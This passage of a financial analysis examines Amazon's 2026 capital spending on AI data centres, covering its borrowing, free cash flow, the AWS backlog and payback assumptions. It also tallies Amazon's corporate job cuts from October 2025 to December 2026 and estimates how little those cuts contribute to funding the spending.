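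Amazon's 71% increase is very large by its own standards, but Otto's totals imply that the industry's spending is rising faster, by 96%. If her group includes all of Amazon's capital spending, Amazon's share of the total falls from about 32% to 28%.

### Largest in dollars, lowest relative to revenue

Amazon is on course to be the largest spender of 2026 in dollars. Its forecast is $15 billion to $25 billion higher than Alphabet's, and by the end of September it had spent about $40 billion more than Alphabet. To overtake Amazon, Alphabet would have to spend more than $88 billion in the fourth quarter, well above the most its plan allows for that quarter.

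Amazon's lead may be short-lived. If all the forecasts are right, Alphabet will spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, Microsoft more than $50 billion and Amazon $47.8 billion, which would put Amazon third. That would be surprising after a quarter in which Amazon spent nearly 50% more than Alphabet, and it is another reason to suspect that Amazon's forecast is too low. Alphabet could take first place in 2027 if it spends $300 billion, though Amazon has promised a significant rise without giving a number.

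Amazon's forecast is the lowest of the five relative to revenue, at 26.5% of expected sales. Meta's is about 55%, based on revenue figures from 杨 (2026), *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*. Using four times the latest quarter's revenue as a rough yearly figure, Microsoft's is about 46% and Alphabet's about 39%. Both percentages are probably a little low, because revenue was smaller earlier in the year. Oracle's forecast exceeds 75% of its revenue on either of its measures.

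Amazon's share is low mainly because its shopping business brings in very large sales at thin margins. AWS had sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter, or $184 billion at a yearly rate. If AWS receives $149 billion to $174 billion of the $220 billion, it is spending 81% to 95% of its sales on new capacity, a higher proportion than Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta spends across its whole business.

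## Where the money comes from and how Amazon expects to earn it back

Until the spring of 2026, Amazon's business brought in enough cash to cover its capital spending. In the twelve months to 30 September 2026, the business fell $42.4 billion short. Amazon has covered the gap mainly by borrowing, and it expects to earn the money back from AWS customers over many years.

### From a surplus to a shortfall

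The table combines the annual results that Amazon (2026) published in February with its later quarterly figures, in billions of dollars.

| Twelve months to | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| June 2026 | 161.4 | 169.0 | –7.6 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | –42.4 |

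The business itself did well. Operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion in the year to September, but capital spending rose by $94.8 billion.

Most of the shortfall came in the third quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow that quarter was about $42.4 billion and capital spending was $75.9 billion, so free cash flow was minus $33.5 billion, according to 董 in *-335亿美元！亚马逊的这个数字，“吓蒙”了市场*. (The twelve-month shortfall is also $42.4 billion, by coincidence.) Analysts had expected free cash flow of minus $7.7 billion. If they forecast operating cash flow correctly, they expected capital spending of about $50 billion, slightly less than in the second quarter.

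If Amazon spends $220 billion in 2026 and its operating cash flow stays at $168.3 billion, the shortfall will be about $52 billion.

### What Amazon has borrowed

Amazon's long-term debt rose from $65.6 billion at the end of 2025 to $173.1 billion at the end of September 2026, according to 董. Amazon borrowed $115.1 billion in new long-term debt over those nine months. It raised $53.4 billion of that in the first quarter, according to its filing for that quarter (Amazon, 2026), and $48.1 billion in the third, which leaves about $13.6 billion for the second.

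The new borrowing exceeds the rise in debt by $7.6 billion. The difference probably comes from repayments and from older bonds that now fall due within a year and so no longer count as long-term. On these figures, long-term debt was between $125 billion and $133 billion at the end of June.

Amazon has sold bonds in several currencies. In June it raised C$14 billion, about US$10 billion, in the largest Canadian-dollar bond sale ever (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon raises C$14 billion in record Canadian dollar bond sale*). A month later it sought at least $25 billion in an eight-part sale (Stanciuc, 2026, *Amazon returns to the bond market for at least $25bn*). Investors' orders for those bonds peaked at $62 billion, so Amazon had no trouble finding lenders (Zawya, *Amazon aims to raise $25bln from bond sale*). In September its first sterling bonds raised £4.25 billion, or $5.76 billion (Sunil, 2026,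 *Amazon raises almost $6 billion in first-ever sterling bond sale*).

Amazon's latest sale, announced on 2 December, is of $13 billion in convertible bonds, which holders can exchange for shares on set terms. Companies usually pay less interest on such bonds, but existing shareholders may end up owning a smaller part of the company. Amazon named debt repayment and AI infrastructure among the uses, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Announces $13 Billion Convertible-Bond Sale for Debt, AI Infrastructure* (2026).

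So far Amazon can easily afford the interest. It rose from $0.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.7 billion a year later, when operating income was $28.1 billion, more than sixteen times as much. Long-term debt roughly equals one year's operating cash flow.

Amazon also drew on its cash, which fell from $86.8 billion to $55.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. These figures appear to exclude marketable securities, which Amazon can sell quickly.

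The new borrowing and the fall in cash add up to about $146 billion, far more than the shortfall in free cash flow. Free cash flow excludes several other uses of money. In the first quarter alone, Amazon spent $15.4 billion on acquisitions and stakes in unlisted companies, and a net $5.6 billion on marketable securities. Not all of the new debt, therefore, went to data centres.

### Obligations outside the debt figure

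At the end of 2025, Amazon had committed to pay $96.4 billion on leases that had not yet begun, according to the *Commitments and Contingencies* note in its annual report. Of that, $61.7 billion is due after 2030. Neither Amazon's long-term debt nor its $220 billion spending plan includes these payments.

The amount that Amazon owed suppliers for property and equipment it had already received rose by $10.2 billion in 2025.

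董 says the debt figures exclude both the sterling bonds and an $8 billion arrangement to buy Nvidia chips through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company set up for a single transaction. The claim about the bonds is doubtful, because Amazon sold them about three weeks before the quarter ended.

Amazon will probably need to borrow heavily again in 2027. It has given no spending figure for that year, but fund managers had expected $320 billion to $375 billion. If operating cash flow grew by another 29%, to about $217 billion, the shortfall would be between $103 billion and $158 billion.

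In July, Baird analyst Colin Sebastian asked Olsavsky where the capital for the next couple of years would come from. Olsavsky replied that Amazon had "a lot of options" and nothing to announce. On the October call, Jassy said, according to 鲍, that Amazon could fund the plan, and he called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

### Jassy's payback argument

Jassy defended the spending most fully on the July call, which Statementdog transcribed. He discussed data centres separately from the servers and networking equipment inside them, because Amazon recovers the cost of each at a different speed.

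A data centre earns nothing for about two years before it opens. Sales begin almost immediately once the servers are running, and Amazon does not have to replace the building for more than thirty years.

Servers and networking equipment, which Amazon buys only a few months ahead, break even in a little less than three years on average, he said. The servers last at least five to six years, and customers now sign contracts of at least five years for most AI capacity. Amazon should therefore collect cash for another two or three years after recovering its costs.

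When those servers wear out, Amazon can put new ones in the same building. Jassy expects each data centre to house at least five or six generations of servers. Later generations should be more profitable because Amazon will not have to pay for the building again.

Amazon is building many data centres at once, so it is currently paying for sites that earn nothing and for servers that have not yet broken even. Jassy expects free cash flow to recover when sales grow faster than capital spending, "which will happen at some point", but he gave no date. He said that AWS had been through the same cycle, over a longer period, in the early years of cloud computing, and that margins on AI were slightly higher than those on the older services had been at the same stage.

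### A worked example with $100 of servers

If Amazon buys $100 of servers and breaks even after 2.9 years, with the cash arriving evenly, the servers return about $34.50 a year, or $172 over five years and $207 over six. The five-year total amounts to a return of about 21% a year. Judging by its interest bill, Amazon borrows at roughly 4.5%.

The result depends heavily on both assumptions. This table shows the total cash that $100 of servers returns.

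| Time to break even | 3 years of use | 4 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | $120 | $160 | $200 | $240 |
| 2.9 years | $103 | $138 | $172 | $207 |
| 3.5 years | $86 | $114 | $143 | $171 |
| 4 years | $75 | $100 | $125 | $150 |

Servers that last only three years would barely earn back their cost with Jassy's break-even time. A five-year life leaves much more room for error, since Amazon would still make a $25 profit on each $100 spent if break-even took four years.

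Amazon's income from the machines is less certain in the sixth year than in the first five. A five-year contract fixes the price for its whole length, but after that Amazon has to rent out the old machines at whatever price customers will pay.

Jassy also did not define "breakeven", so the example assumes he meant cash left over after electricity, staff and other running costs. If he meant sales before those costs, the returns are much lower. The example leaves out tax and the possibility that some servers sit idle.

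It also leaves out the cost of the building. If each $100 of servers needs a $50 share of a building, and Amazon pays for the building two years before it opens, Amazon needs about 4.4 years after opening to recover the full $150. The $50 is an assumption, because Amazon doesn't publish the ratio. The first five years of use leave a surplus of only $22, but each later generation of servers leaves $72 because the building is already paid for. Over thirty years and six generations, the yearly return is about 11%, roughly half the figure for servers alone.

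An 11% return is still well above the cost of Amazon's debt, but Amazon earns it only if customers keep renting the building for decades, which a five-year contract can't guarantee.

### Why cash can fall while each server pays for itself

This hypothetical example uses the same servers and leaves out the buildings. Each purchase starts earning the year after Amazon makes it. Purchases grow by 70% a year, about the rate Amazon plans for 2026, until the third year, and then stop growing.

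| Year | Spending on servers | Cash from earlier servers | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $0 | –$100 |
| 2 | $170 | $34 | –$136 |
| 3 | $289 | $93 | –$196 |
| 4 | $289 | $193 | –$96 |
| 5 | $289 | $292 | +$3 |
| 6 | $289 | $392 | +$103 |

Every server in this example is a good investment, yet the company's own cash falls short for four years. The shortfall starts to shrink only when spending stops growing. Amazon's negative free cash flow therefore does not prove that its investments are bad.

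Early shortfalls don't prove that the investments are good, either. If each server returned only $15 a year, the first three years would look much the same, with shortfalls of $100, $155 and $249. Outsiders have to judge the spending by AWS's sales, margins and contracts.

### Do AWS's results support the argument?

AWS is growing quickly for its size. Its sales rose 24% year over year in the last quarter of 2025, then 28%, 36.7% and 39.3% in the first three quarters of 2026. Jassy expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. D'Innocenzio reports that Jassy thinks AWS will have more than $1 trillion in yearly sales within five to ten years. Reaching $1 trillion from the present yearly rate of $184 billion would take growth of about 40% a year for five years or 18% a year for ten.

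Despite the 39.3% figure, AWS's growth from one quarter to the next slowed from 12% in the second quarter to 9% in the third. Sales rose by $4.6 billion between the first and second quarters and by $3.8 billion between the second and third. Growth of 9% a quarter compounds to about 41% a year, just enough to meet Jassy's forecast.

Margins have held up as well. In July, JPMorgan analyst Doug Anmuth told Olsavsky that many people had assumed AI work would be less profitable, at least in the near term. Olsavsky attributed AWS's 39% margin to greater efficiency and better use of its capacity, and warned that margins would fluctuate. In the third quarter, AWS's margin was 38.7%, up from about 34.5% a year earlier.

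The margin fell from 39.4% in the second quarter to 38.7% in the third, which 董 treats as a bad sign. But Olsavsky estimated that an accounting gain on energy contracts had added about 1.3 percentage points to the second-quarter figure. Without that gain, the second-quarter margin would have been about 38.1%, so the underlying margin rose unless the third quarter included a similar gain.

AWS's high margin is weak evidence that Amazon will earn back its new spending. The margin covers all of AWS, including older services running on servers Amazon bought years ago, and the cost of unfinished data centres does not yet reduce profit.

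Sales provide a rough check on Jassy's claim of a three-year payback. AWS's yearly sales rate rose by about $52 billion in the year to September. If AWS received 68% to 79% of Amazon's capital spending in that period, it received $143 billion to $166 billion. Each $100 of capital spending therefore came with $31 to $36 of extra yearly sales, before running costs. A three-year payback would require roughly that much cash a year after those costs, so the spending as a whole is not yet close to achieving one.

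But Jassy made the claim only for servers and networking equipment. If these made up half of the spending, each $100 spent on them came with $63 to $73 of extra yearly sales, and Amazon would need to keep about half of that as cash for his figure to hold. This is plausible, because AWS keeps 38.7% of its sales after deducting depreciation and a larger share before. The return on the rest of the spending depends on what AWS sells once the new buildings open.

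### What the $578 billion backlog covers

AWS already has contracts for many of those future sales. Amazon's backlog, the value of signed contracts for services it has not yet delivered, was $578 billion at the end of September, up from $496 billion in June. Gawrelski calculated in July that the June backlog was 2.5 times the backlog in the third quarter of 2025, so it has almost tripled in a year.

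The contracts have an average of 6.1 years left, weighted by value, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026). If customers used the services evenly over that time, Amazon would collect about $95 billion a year, around half of AWS's current sales. Use will probably be uneven, because some customers have reserved capacity that won't open until 2027 or 2028.

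The backlog therefore supports the claim that Amazon has customers for much of what it is building. It does not guarantee 40% growth, which also depends on new contracts and on customers who pay for what they use without a contract. A backlog also does not measure profit, since Amazon still has to pay for the equipment and electricity needed to deliver the services.

### Will the servers last long enough?

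A server can become obsolete long before it breaks. A new chip that does twice the work with the same electricity may earn more than the old one would. Amazon might then be better off replacing a working server after four years than keeping it for six.

In its 2024 annual report, Amazon shortened the expected life of some servers and networking equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. The change supports the lower end of Jassy's "five to six years" for that equipment.

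Jassy replies that AWS has a strong record of breaking even sooner and extending the life of its equipment without making the service worse. But much of that record comes from ordinary servers, and AI accelerators have changed more quickly.

Long contracts are a better defence against obsolescence, because a customer that has agreed to pay for five years bears the cost if its chips fall behind in year three. The shortage of capacity also helps, because customers who cannot get the newest chips will rent older ones. Obsolescence would hurt Amazon most if demand weakened and a large customer could no longer pay.

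### Reliance on a few AI laboratories

In July Jassy compared demand for AI to a barbell. At one end, the AI laboratories use "gobs and gobs of compute", and a few applications such as Claude Code and ChatGPT have been very successful. At the other end, companies use AI to save money on tasks such as customer service and fraud detection. The middle consists of the ordinary programs that businesses run every day, most of which still make little use of AI.

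He expects the middle to become the largest part of the market, but he said he did not know whether it would grow as steeply as the laboratories' demand had. Amazon is building for all three groups, but much of its AI demand comes from a few companies.

In February 2026, OpenAI and Amazon announced that OpenAI's existing $38 billion agreement with AWS would grow by $100 billion over eight years, to about $138 billion. Anthropic's minimum commitment of $110 billion over ten years averages $11 billion a year, or 6% of AWS's current sales. If the backlog included both commitments in full, OpenAI and Anthropic would account for about 43% of it.

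Anthropic has made similar promises to Microsoft, Alphabet and SpaceXAI, so Amazon is relying on a customer that must also pay them. Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power total at least $389.9 billion, Herrera reports from the prospectus for its stock market listing.

AWS depends less on AI than the spending might suggest. In July its AI sales were running at just over $25 billion a year, or 15% of AWS's total. AWS's yearly sales rate had risen by $45 billion since June 2025, so even if all the AI sales were new, other services must have provided about $20 billion of the increase. But the laboratories buy some of those services too.

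That figure makes AWS look safer but the AI spending harder to justify. Amazon is spending most of its capital budget on AI and AWS, and AI's direct sales are still small by comparison. Jassy argues that AI and Amazon's other cloud services grow together, because companies that adopt AI also need more storage, databases and general-purpose processors. He also expects older systems to keep moving to the cloud. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* (2026) quotes his estimate that 85% of companies' IT spending is still outside the cloud.

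Amazon also sells access to many AI models from different developers through Bedrock, an AWS service. Jassy predicted in October that within two to three years, six to eight models would each be able to handle at least 95% of workloads (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). If customers switch from one laboratory's model to another's, AWS can still earn money from them. Offering many models would not protect Amazon if overall demand for AI fell, or if the laboratories could no longer raise enough money to pay for the capacity they had reserved.

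### Amazon as Anthropic's investor and supplier

Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more. 快科技 cited a "further $25 billion", which fits these figures if Amazon had already paid $10 billion of it. Anthropic also buys computing power from Amazon. Critics call such arrangements circular finance because a supplier gives a customer money that the customer can use to buy the supplier's products. The sales then look like evidence of demand, even though the supplier has paid for some of them.

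The accounting makes this circular flow of money look better than it is. If Amazon invests $1 in Anthropic, that dollar reduces neither AWS's profit nor Amazon's free cash flow. If Anthropic then spends the dollar at AWS, it adds to Amazon's sales and operating cash flow, so free cash flow rises by $1 before running costs. Yet Amazon has only got its own money back, and has in effect exchanged services for a stake in Anthropic.

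Circular finance can explain only part of Anthropic's $110 billion commitment. Even if Amazon invested the full $33 billion and Anthropic spent all of it at AWS, at least $77 billion would have to come from other investors or Anthropic's own customers. The stock market listing gives Anthropic another way to raise money from outsiders. Circular finance is therefore a reason to discount only part of the $578 billion backlog.

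A larger danger for Amazon is that several losses could come at once. Anthropic owes the $110 billion whether or not it uses the services, but Amazon will receive the full amount only if Anthropic can pay. If Anthropic ran short of money, Amazon could lose sales and its stake in Anthropic could fall in value, while Amazon would still owe interest on its bonds.

Amazon's best protection is the shortage that Jassy describes. If Anthropic lost business to a rival laboratory, other customers could take over the capacity it no longer used. This would be much harder if the whole industry were cutting back, because Amazon would need new customers just as the data centres it is now building came into service.

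## The corporate job cuts from October 2025 to December 2026

Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs in two large rounds, in October 2025 and January 2026. Since then it has made a series of much smaller cuts, the latest on 1 December 2026.

| Date | Corporate jobs cut | Units or places affected | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | About 14,000 | Many units, including devices, advertising, Prime Video, human resources and AWS | Company memo |
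| December 2025 | 84 | Washington state | Local press |
| 28 January 2026 | About 16,000 | Many units, worldwide | Company memo |
| March 2026 | About 200 | Core retail, including fashion, Prime and private-label brands | Press reports |
| Spring 2026 | 135 | An office in New York City | Company disclosure |
| 2 July 2026 | 57 | Seattle and Bellevue, Washington | State notice |
| 22 July 2026 | Not disclosed | Artificial general intelligence group | None |
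| 31 August 2026 | 121, including some warehouse jobs | Seattle, Bellevue and Sumner, Washington | State notice |
| 7 October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Mainly Stores, in the US, India and the UK | One unnamed person |
| 28 October 2026 | About 250 | Devices and services | Press reports |
| 1 December 2026 | A few hundred, or fewer than 1,000 | Books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources | Press reports, one citing an unnamed person |

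If "hundreds" means at least 200, the smaller cuts with known numbers add up to between about 1,200 and 2,900 jobs. The two large rounds therefore make up more than 90% of the total.

### The two large rounds

Amazon gave totals for both large rounds, which makes them the most reliable figures, but they measure slightly different things. In her October memo, Beth Galetti, Amazon's head of human resources, wrote that Amazon would cut in some areas and hire in others, for "an overall reduction in our corporate workforce of approximately 14,000 roles" (CRN, *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’*). Read literally, that is a net figure, so Amazon may have dismissed more than 14,000 people. In her January memo, she wrote that the reductions would affect about 16,000 roles and did not subtract new hires (Amazon, 2026). The usual total of 30,000 adds the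 two figures.

The October and January rounds were probably parts of one reorganisation. The day before the October announcement, Reuters reported that the cuts could eventually reach 30,000, according to GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. In January, Galetti said that many teams had finished their changes in October and the others had needed until January. If the two rounds were one reorganisation, Amazon had planned most of the cuts before it published its first spending forecast for 2026, in February.

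Galetti also told staff in January that broad reductions every few months were "not our plan", but that every team would continue to make adjustments. The smaller cuts began within weeks. Amazon has so far kept to its plan to avoid frequent broad reductions, since no later round has been nearly as large as the first two.

### How firm the later numbers are

One unnamed person told Reuters that the 7 October round cut "fewer than 1,000" jobs, and a state notice allows a rough check on that figure. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires large US employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, and states publish the notices. *Filing* (Bishop, 2026) reported in November that about 95 jobs in a new Washington notice belonged to the retail cuts that Amazon had already confirmed. Washington had accounted for 15% of the jobs cut in the two large rounds. If its share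 was the same this time, the October round cut about 630 jobs.

That estimate could easily be off by a few hundred, because Amazon spread the October cuts over three countries and its customer service staff may be less concentrated around Seattle than its engineers. But it fits both "hundreds" and "fewer than 1,000".

The December figure is just as imprecise. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026), Reuters again reported fewer than 1,000 cuts, citing one unnamed person, while GeekWire reported a compatible figure of a few hundred. Amazon published neither a total nor a breakdown by unit, and a spokesperson told KIRO 7 only that the cuts involved a "relatively small number of roles" (*Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026). James's *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (2026) also reported hundreds of cuts, across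 retail and human resources.

Reports agree more closely on the late October cuts in devices and services, the division that makes Kindle e-readers and products that use the Alexa voice assistant. Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026) and Prokerala's *Amazon lays off nearly 250 employees from devices and services division* (2026) both give about 250. The March figure of 200 is less well supported because Dutt (2026), in *Amazon Stock In Focus After Reported Layoffs*, took it from other media reports, though Amazon confirmed that it had made cuts.

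### Cuts among Amazon's own AI staff

In July Amazon cut jobs in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) group, which develops the company's own AI models. AGI usually means AI that can match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Amazon did not say how many jobs it cut. According to The News International's *Amazon lays off employees in artificial general intelligence division* (2026), the cuts affected teams including AGI Data Services and AGI Information. They followed the departure of the group's head, Rohit Prasad, and a reorganisation under another senior executive, Peter DeSantis. Eight days after the cuts, Amazon raised its forecast for capital spending, most of which goes to AI and AWS.

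A later state notice may cover part of this round. On 31 August Amazon notified Washington state of 121 job cuts, and FOX 13 Seattle's *Amazon lays off 121 employees from multiple WA locations* reported that 66 people would leave by 20 October. That date is exactly 90 days after Amazon announced the AGI cuts, and Amazon usually gives 90 days' notice. The 121 jobs also included several kinds of scientist. If the two overlap, some of the 121 jobs in the table are not a separate round.

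The notice also covers some warehouse jobs. *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington* (Schlosser, 2026) reports that the largest group, 49 people in one Bellevue building, ranged from entry-level software engineers to a vice president of legal.

Adding up state layoff notices overstates Amazon's corporate job cuts because the notices also cover warehouses and shops. The website US WARN layoff notices collects the filings and lists corporate and other cuts together. In New York, the closure of a Buffalo facility was due to eliminate 542 jobs, compared with 135 at the corporate office, according to the Miami Herald. In Washington, Amazon laid off about 400 people when it decided to close its Amazon Go and Amazon Fresh shops.

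### The share of corporate staff

Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon had about 350,000 corporate employees in October 2025, out of about 1.56 million employees in total. By those figures, the two large rounds of cuts eliminated 8.6% of corporate jobs and 1.9% of all jobs.

The 350,000 figure is approximate. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* used it in February 2026, after the first 14,000 cuts, to calculate that the January round affected about 4.5% of corporate staff. If Amazon had 350,000 corporate employees before October, it had about 336,000 by January, and the January round affected closer to 4.8%. If it started with 300,000, the two rounds together removed 10%.

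The two rounds of cuts were together the largest in Amazon's corporate history. Amazon cut 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, 10% fewer than in the recent rounds.

### Which occupations lost jobs

Amazon has not published the occupations of everyone it dismissed, but its Washington state layoff notices list job titles for 2,303 jobs in October 2025 and 2,198 in January 2026. These make up 15% of the two rounds and cover the area around Amazon's headquarters, not its offices in other states or abroad.

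Software engineers were the largest group both times. In October they held more than 600 of the 2,303 jobs cut, or over a quarter, and GeekWire also counted more than 500 manager-level titles. Recruiters and staff in human resources, marketing, advertising and legal work also lost jobs. Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025) put the losses within Seattle at roughly 1,800, including about 361 in a single office tower.

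The January cuts fell more heavily on technical teams than the October cuts had. More than half were in Amazon's core product and engineering organisations, according to GeekWire, and the January list had few of the legal, tax and advertising sales jobs seen in October. CRN found software engineers of three grades on the January list, along with data engineers, designers, economists, executive assistants and several directors, including directors of finance and research science.

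These lists don't show whether Amazon singled out software engineers, who may simply be the largest occupation at its headquarters. Determining that would require knowing how many engineers worked there before the cuts. If engineers made up a quarter of Amazon's Washington corporate staff, they lost jobs at about the same rate as everyone else in October.

Product managers and program managers often run a product or project without supervising anyone, so dismissing them doesn't necessarily remove a layer of management. GeekWire based its conclusion more narrowly on the many "Manager III" and "Senior Manager" titles in software and product teams in January, which do suggest that Amazon was removing supervisors.

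Amazon cut a smaller share of its corporate jobs in Washington than it did across the company. KIRO 7 put Amazon's corporate staff in the state at about 65,000 before the 2025 layoffs. Amazon cut 4,501 of those jobs in the two large rounds, or 6.9%, compared with 8.6% company-wide.

The kinds of jobs cut have varied since then. Most of the people who lost jobs in devices and services were software developers, Prokerala reported, whereas the 7 October round also affected customer service and the teams that support outside sellers.

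### Hiring and total headcount

Amazon continued to hire throughout the cuts. Galetti wrote in January that it would keep recruiting in areas "critical to our future", and AWS recruiters later approached some of the people Amazon had laid off.

Amazon's total headcount rose from about 1,576,000 at the end of 2025 to 1,595,000 in June 2026, even though most of the people dismissed in the two large rounds probably left during those six months. Staff who received 90 days' notice on 28 October 2025 would have left on 26 January. In Washington, the January round took effect between late April and late June.

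Amazon's headcount rose by 19,000 in the first half of 2026. If all 30,000 people whose corporate jobs were cut left in that period, Amazon must have added a net 49,000 people elsewhere. The real number is probably lower, because some of the 30,000 found other jobs at Amazon and some left before January. Most of the new jobs were probably in warehouses and delivery, where most of Amazon's employees work, so the rise in headcount is not evidence that Amazon refilled the corporate jobs.

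Amazon also planned to hire 300,000 seasonal workers for the holidays, ten times as many people as it cut in the two large rounds. These jobs last weeks or months and mostly involve packing and delivering orders, so they are no substitute for permanent jobs in software or human resources. Seasonal hiring also doesn't explain the rise in Amazon's reported headcount, which excludes temporary workers and grew between January and June, outside the holiday season.

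### What Amazon offered the people it dismissed

In both large rounds, Amazon gave most affected staff in the US 90 days to look for another job inside the company. Those who did not find one, or chose not to look, would receive severance pay, help finding work elsewhere, and health insurance where applicable. The January memo gave no amounts, and terms outside the US depended on local requirements.

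WARN already required 60 days' notice. Amazon's January notice, quoted in Dailyfly's *Nearly 2,200 Seattle-area jobs included in latest round of Amazon corporate layoffs*, promised at least 90. The October email quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) told staff that their employment would end after "a non-working period", so they remained employees for a time but had no duties.

Amazon promised that its recruiters would prioritize these candidates, although it was dismissing many recruiters at the same time. Employees who secured a transfer before their leaving date stayed at Amazon, so the numbers in the notices are upper limits on how many people left. Amazon has not said how many transferred.

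Amazon offered similar terms in the smaller rounds. US staff in the AGI group received 90 days of pay and benefits and outplacement support, and were eligible for severance. EconoTimes reported that in December, employees who did not move to another job within the company could qualify for severance, outplacement services and health insurance, with terms that varied by location.

People looking for work outside Amazon faced a weak job market in the Seattle area, which lost 12,900 jobs in 2025, its first annual decline since 2009. Microsoft cut more than 3,200 jobs in Washington that year. Expedia and Meta laid off hundreds of workers in January 2026, and by early February T-Mobile was cutting nearly 400 jobs.

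### Reactions in Seattle

Some Amazon employees linked the October 2025 cuts to the company's rapid move to AI. KUOW, a Seattle public radio station, reported that employees were warning about the risks of that move. They had reason to expect further cuts, since Jassy had told them in June 2025 that AI would probably shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years.

The January announcement also went badly. Amazon sent staff an email referring to Galetti's memo a day before she published it, according to The Spokesman-Review. Rumours of January layoffs had circulated inside the company for months.

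Local businesses worried about the loss of office workers. Jon Scholes, president of the Downtown Seattle Association, said that a change on this scale "has ripple effects on the community". Amazon had brought its corporate staff back to the office five days a week in 2025. Nearby shops and restaurants had welcomed that policy, though some employees were less welcoming of it.

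## Whether the job cuts pay for the data centres

Some commentators argue that Amazon's job cuts supply cash for data centres, and others that the cuts protect profit from the data centres' depreciation. The second argument is easier to defend, because the pay of 30,000 people is a tiny fraction of $220 billion of purchases but a much larger fraction of the depreciation those purchases add to Amazon's costs each year.

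### Who has made the claim

In mid-October 2025, two weeks before the first large round of job cuts, Fortune (2025) reported that Amazon was looking for ways to lower employee costs while it invested aggressively in AI. Baxtel, a trade site about data centres, later discussed the savings from the cuts alongside a 69% fall in free cash flow. 快科技 made the most direct claim, that all the money saved was going into AI.

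The news site Verdict argued that the job cuts help pay for the data centres indirectly. It said AWS's profit comes nowhere near covering Amazon's investment, so Amazon has to keep borrowing, and the savings help it borrow by keeping its finances healthy. But the argument relies on a poor comparison between AWS's operating income for 2024, about $40 billion, and planned capital spending of $118 billion for 2025. This leaves out the cash from the shopping business and treats depreciation as if it used cash. Amazon's total operating cash flow was enough to cover its capital spending in 2025.

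In a statement that Fortune quoted in October 2025, Neil Saunders, a managing director at the research firm GlobalData, said Amazon "needs to act if it wants to continue with a good bottom-line performance", especially given how much it was investing in logistics and AI.

### How much 30,000 jobs save

Estimates of what a corporate job costs Amazon vary widely. Baxtel put median total pay at about $217,000 a year. Gergely Orosz, in *The Pulse*, part of his newsletter for software engineers, estimated that the first 14,000 people cut had cost $2 billion to $4 billion a year, or about $143,000 to $286,000 each. Both estimates cover only pay, so the table uses a range of $150,000 to $350,000 to allow for payroll taxes, benefits and office space. The last column assumes that Amazon spends its $220 billion evenly over the year, or about $600 million a day.

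| Assumed yearly cost of a job | Yearly saving from 30,000 jobs | Share of $220 billion | Days of capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $4.5 billion | 2.0% | 7 |
| $217,000 | $6.5 billion | 3.0% | 11 |
| $250,000 | $7.5 billion | 3.4% | 12 |
| $350,000 | $10.5 billion | 4.8% | 17 |

At $250,000 a job, the round of 7 October 2026 saves at most $250 million a year, or about ten hours of capital spending. Amazon would need to cut 880,000 such jobs to cover the full $220 billion, and it has only about 350,000 corporate employees. Dismissing them all would save $87.5 billion a year.

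Orosz reached the same conclusion about the first round by comparing the savings with the $11 billion Amazon had spent on Project Rainier, a group of data centres where Anthropic trains its models. The savings would have covered less than half of that. He added that Amazon had $93 billion in reserves and about $32 billion of free cash flow, so it could build three more projects like Rainier without touching the reserves.

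That free cash flow figure was too high. Amazon had just reported $14.8 billion for the previous twelve months, enough for one more Project Rainier. Free cash flow has since turned negative, so Amazon no longer has the spare cash Orosz described, though his comparison of sizes still holds.

The savings from the job cuts look more significant when compared only with the spending that Amazon's operations don't cover, since that is the only part that needs outside money. This shortfall was $42.4 billion in the year to September 2026, and a full year's savings would equal between 11% and 25% of it, depending on what each job costs.

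### What is left after severance

Job cuts cost money before they save any. In its 2025 annual report, Amazon estimated its severance costs for the year at about $2.7 billion, including $1.8 billion in the third quarter and $730 million in the fourth. The third quarter ended four weeks before Amazon announced the first large round of cuts, so the $1.8 billion charge suggests that the company had largely settled its plans by the end of that quarter.

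If the charges for those two quarters covered both large rounds, they come to about $84,000 a job. Amazon did not single out any further severance charge when it explained operating income in its releases for the second and third quarters of 2026. If each job cut saves $250,000 a year, the savings cover the severance in about four months, so severance reduces the total savings over several years only slightly.

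In 2026, the year of the $220 billion plan, Amazon saves the equivalent of about 22,500 full-year jobs rather than 30,000, because most of the people dismissed in the two large rounds stayed on the payroll for part of the year. This rough calculation shows how much money that frees for data centres.

| Step | $ billion |
|---|---|
| 22,500 jobs at $250,000 each | 5.6 |
| Less severance, if Amazon pays nearly all of it in 2026 | –2.5 |
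| Less pay in shares, which uses no cash | –1.2 |
| Cash left over | 1.9 |

The figure for shares assumes that all of Amazon's stock awards go to corporate staff. Those awards totalled $19.3 billion in the year to June, or about $55,000 per corporate employee. The $1.9 billion that remains is less than 1% of the capital spending planned for 2026.

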